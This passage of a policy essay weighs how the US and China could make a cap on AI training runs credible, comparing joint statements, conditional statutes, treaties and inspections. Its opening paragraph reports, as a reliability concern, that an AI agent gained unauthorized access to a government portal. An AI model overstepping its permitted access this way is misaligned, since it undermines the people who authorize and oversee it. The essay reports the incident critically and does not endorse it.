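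The idea depends on solving problems that the article treats as unresolved, most obviously reliability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. A foreign government would want to see agents obey their own developers' rules before trusting them to obey a treaty.

Even perfect obedience in an agent would not settle who controls it. A government that can build a treaty-following agent can also retrain or replace it, and its partner would need inspections to know which agent was running. People can also start a forbidden training run themselves. In American practice, a president can also withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, and one notice of withdrawal would release every agent at once unless their designers had provided otherwise.

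A legislature could close that gap by making it illegal to deploy an agent without the safeguard, or to remove the safeguard without a new law. But then the statute would be the restraint, and the agents would make violations harder. The proposal looks more useful as a supplement to legislative restraint than as a replacement. China would gain more from an independent technical check because statutes restrain its leadership much less, but outsiders would also find it harder to verify one there.

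### What legislators are asking for

Some members of Congress want a say in an agreement with China. On September 23, 2026, the day before the Washington summit, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how advanced models are developed, tested and used. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators wanted technical ways to check compliance and urged Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They compared the task to negotiating nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union.

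"Formal agreement" could mean anything from a sole executive agreement to a treaty. The letter's signers would provide 17 of the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. All of them belong to the party that doesn't hold the presidency, so Beijing can take the letter as evidence that a later Democratic president might keep an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence that this Senate would approve one. A treaty also can't reach the Senate unless the president sends it, and Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

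Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to act by statute, without waiting for China. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar also wants the next Congress to take up a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

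If it passed, the bill would be an unusually firm commitment, since no president could lift the ban alone. It would also give China the American side of a bargain with nothing in return. If Scher and colleagues are right that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, the ban would do little to prevent superintelligence unless other countries followed. The bill could still be useful as an offer if Congress wrote it to take effect when China adopted similar limits. Either way, its sponsors would have to override Trump's veto or wait for another president.

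On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The legislature had already added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article supports the technology's development and calls for better monitoring of its risks, but in terms so general that they give a foreign partner almost no information.

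A new Chinese law could codify a pledge to the United States if it stated the cap as a number, named the ministry responsible and gave that ministry the money and power to inspect data centers. China's trouble with ozone-destroying gases showed how much such details matter when companies profit from a breach. American officials should also check whom the law exempts. China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If an AI law did the same for military computing, China could enforce the cap strictly against its companies while its army trained models without limit. An American statute that exempted national security would have the same gap.

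### From a statement to a law

No single legal form does everything the cap would need, so the governments could use several in order, starting with a joint statement, then matching statutes, and finally a treaty that limits withdrawal.

The statement would be a single signed text, unlike the parallel ones of September. It would give the cap as a number and commit each country to a trial inspection of one or two data centers. A president could agree to this in days, without triggering section 2573(b). The statement would not be legally binding, but the trial inspections would let each side see how the other behaved before either gave up anything important.

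Many such efforts stop at this point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that when leaders endorse cooperation but lack agencies that can test models and set thresholds, the result is "a channel rather than a process". It adds that the United States replaces much of its senior staff every four years. The officials who run the trial inspections may therefore have left before Congress takes up the law.

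Next, each country would pass a statute that took effect only when the other's did. That condition would protect the United States from acting alone, and the statutes would give both governments power over their companies. The American statute would need a carefully drafted clause saying when it lapsed. Without one, Congress might have to keep restraining American companies after China had stopped restraining its own. But if the law lapsed whenever the president declared that China was cheating, a president who had tired of the cap could end it with a declaration. Countries outside the agreement could also trigger a badly drafted clause. The 1992 law's ban on nuclear testing lapsed when India and Pakistan tested, though neither had been a party to the bargain. An AI law could avoid both problems by making the lapse depend on a finding from the inspectors, or on a vote of Congress within a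 fixed time.

The treaty would come last. It would require a year's notice of withdrawal, and the Senate's resolution would include a condition that the president could not withdraw without the consent of Congress. That condition would need an exception for a serious violation by the other side, since a country that had caught its rival training a forbidden model could not wait for a debate. For example, the president might be allowed to suspend the cap for 60 days, after which it would return unless Congress had voted to leave. The executive branch might well claim that the condition was unconstitutional, as it did with the notice period for the Open Skies Treaty. Even so, a president would find it harder to defy the Senate's express terms than to leave a treaty that had no such terms.

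Putting the treaty last lets senators judge the agreement by its inspection record. It also means winning two hard votes in Congress instead of one, while AI changes much faster than nuclear missiles did. The Senate voted on New START more than eight months after it was signed, even though that treaty had a popular subject and a predecessor to copy.

For a cap on training runs, Oona Hathaway's alternative therefore looks better than it does for most arms control. A single law could approve the agreement, forbid companies to exceed the cap and bar the president from withdrawing without Congress, as the 2023 law does for NATO. It would satisfy section 2573(b), and it would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster instead of the 67 needed for a treaty. The signal would be a little weaker than a treaty's, but at these stakes the signal is less important than the restrictions on companies and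 the president.

China can pass the same statute, but its legislature would not vote on it independently. The credibility of China's promise would depend instead on how much Chinese and American inspectors could see, and on whether Beijing expected to lose more than it gained if they caught a violation. American negotiators would do better to use their leverage on the voting rule for challenge inspections than on the form of China's ratification.
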